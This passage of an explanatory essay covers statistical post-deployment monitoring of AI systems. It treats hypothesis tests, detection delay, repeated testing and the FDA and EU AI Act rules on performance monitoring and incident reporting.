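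After an update, the operator also has to decide what to do with the old baseline. Xie notes that a change of regime may require an operator to suspend old calibration guarantees and rebuild them. The operator should then re-estimate the reading error and the volatility. The threshold should stay at 6.5% if the operator chose it because of harm, since a compliant answer is no less harmful when such answers have become normal.

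### The case for statistical guarantees

Many organisations have no procedure of this kind. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that monitoring should consist of hypothesis tests with explicit error rates, because manual and sporadic checks may reveal a decline only after patients are harmed. The paper covers predictive models, such as those for diagnosis, and deliberately excludes language models.

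Their central test compares performance before deployment, $M_0$, with performance now, $M_1$:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest tolerable loss, which depends on what is clinically meaningful. A second test compares current performance with a fixed minimum, like the threshold in the worked example. The advantage of this approach over a bare threshold is that the operator must state a tolerance and an error rate before seeing the data.

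Dolin and colleagues consider three rivals:

- Continual learning updates the model as data arrive, but it needs frequent labels and makes it hard to keep track of versions.
- Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability that a change has happened, but it depends on prior assumptions that are rarely reliable in clinics.
- Conformal methods, which make few assumptions about the data's distribution, require observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

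They call exchangeability fragile in healthcare, where data are correlated over time and within sites. But their own tests make the stronger assumption that observations at each date are independent and come from one distribution. They also acknowledge that most existing tests detect gradual change poorly and that labels are scarce.

The null hypothesis $H_0$ in these tests is that performance is acceptable. Dolin and colleagues recommend the first test for demonstrating sustained performance, but when labels are scarce, a failure to reject $H_0$ may only mean that the sample was small. Suppose an operator uses 100 labelled answers to test, at the 5% level, whether the compliance rate exceeds 8%. A model with a true rate of 12% would pass 69% of the time. To demonstrate that a model is still acceptable, the operator would have to swap the hypotheses and require evidence that the rate is below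 8%.

Repeated testing causes a further problem, because a false-alarm guarantee for one comparison does not hold across weekly tests. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant with a constant hallucination rate of 28% and a threshold of 30%. Over 50 weeks, separate weekly intervals gave four false alarms, and a monitor designed for repeated checks gave none. However, limiting false alarms does not limit the delay in detecting a real rise. In a second simulation, the rate began to rise after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18, but the monitor did not raise its alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. The operator had set the monitor to allow up to a 30% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so a stricter setting would have delayed detection further.

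Rotalinti and colleagues, whose review reports the consensus of a working group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, put more weight on clinical judgement. The size of a statistical change can be a poor guide to how much it matters to patients. They want the response to depend on the speed, size, cause and impact of a change, and they call the right monitoring frequency "inherently context-dependent". This dependence on context is a good reason not to prescribe one threshold for every system, but it also makes it easy for a provider to avoid committing to any number. The provider should at least have to write down its own threshold and acceptable delay in advance.

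### What official texts require

In January 2025, the US FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports that the agency advised device makers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale, so that they can notice and address changes. That advice includes no deadline for noticing them. Such plans would describe how the manufacturer collects and analyses data, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. The FDA later asked the public how to measure performance in use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that, in its paper, the agency observed that retrospective tests and static benchmarks do not effectively predict how devices behave in changing real-world settings. Dolin and colleagues add that the US National Institute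 of Standards and Technology treats monitoring after deployment as a cornerstone of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

The European Union has binding rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain AI in regulated products. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must follow a written plan to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The article does not specify a metric, a threshold or a maximum time to detection.

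*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* loosened the framework. It removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard template for the plan and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. It also postponed the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check, to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* nevertheless dates the monitoring duty for some product-related systems to 2 August 2026.

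The AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 73*). Because the 15 days start when the provider becomes aware, a provider that discovers a two-year-old fault today can still meet the deadline.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, comes closer to limiting the delay for the most advanced general-purpose models. Its deadlines for reporting incidents, from 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, also start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. But signatories commit to lighter evaluations at trigger points, which may include fixed times, and to a full risk assessment before they release a deliberate change to a model. For their most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at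 least every six months.

This re-evaluation has a fixed schedule, with exceptions. One exception waives the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what its set-up lets it do) have not changed since the last report. A provider can know this only from its own monitoring. If an alarm has missed a change, the provider may skip the assessment that would have revealed it.
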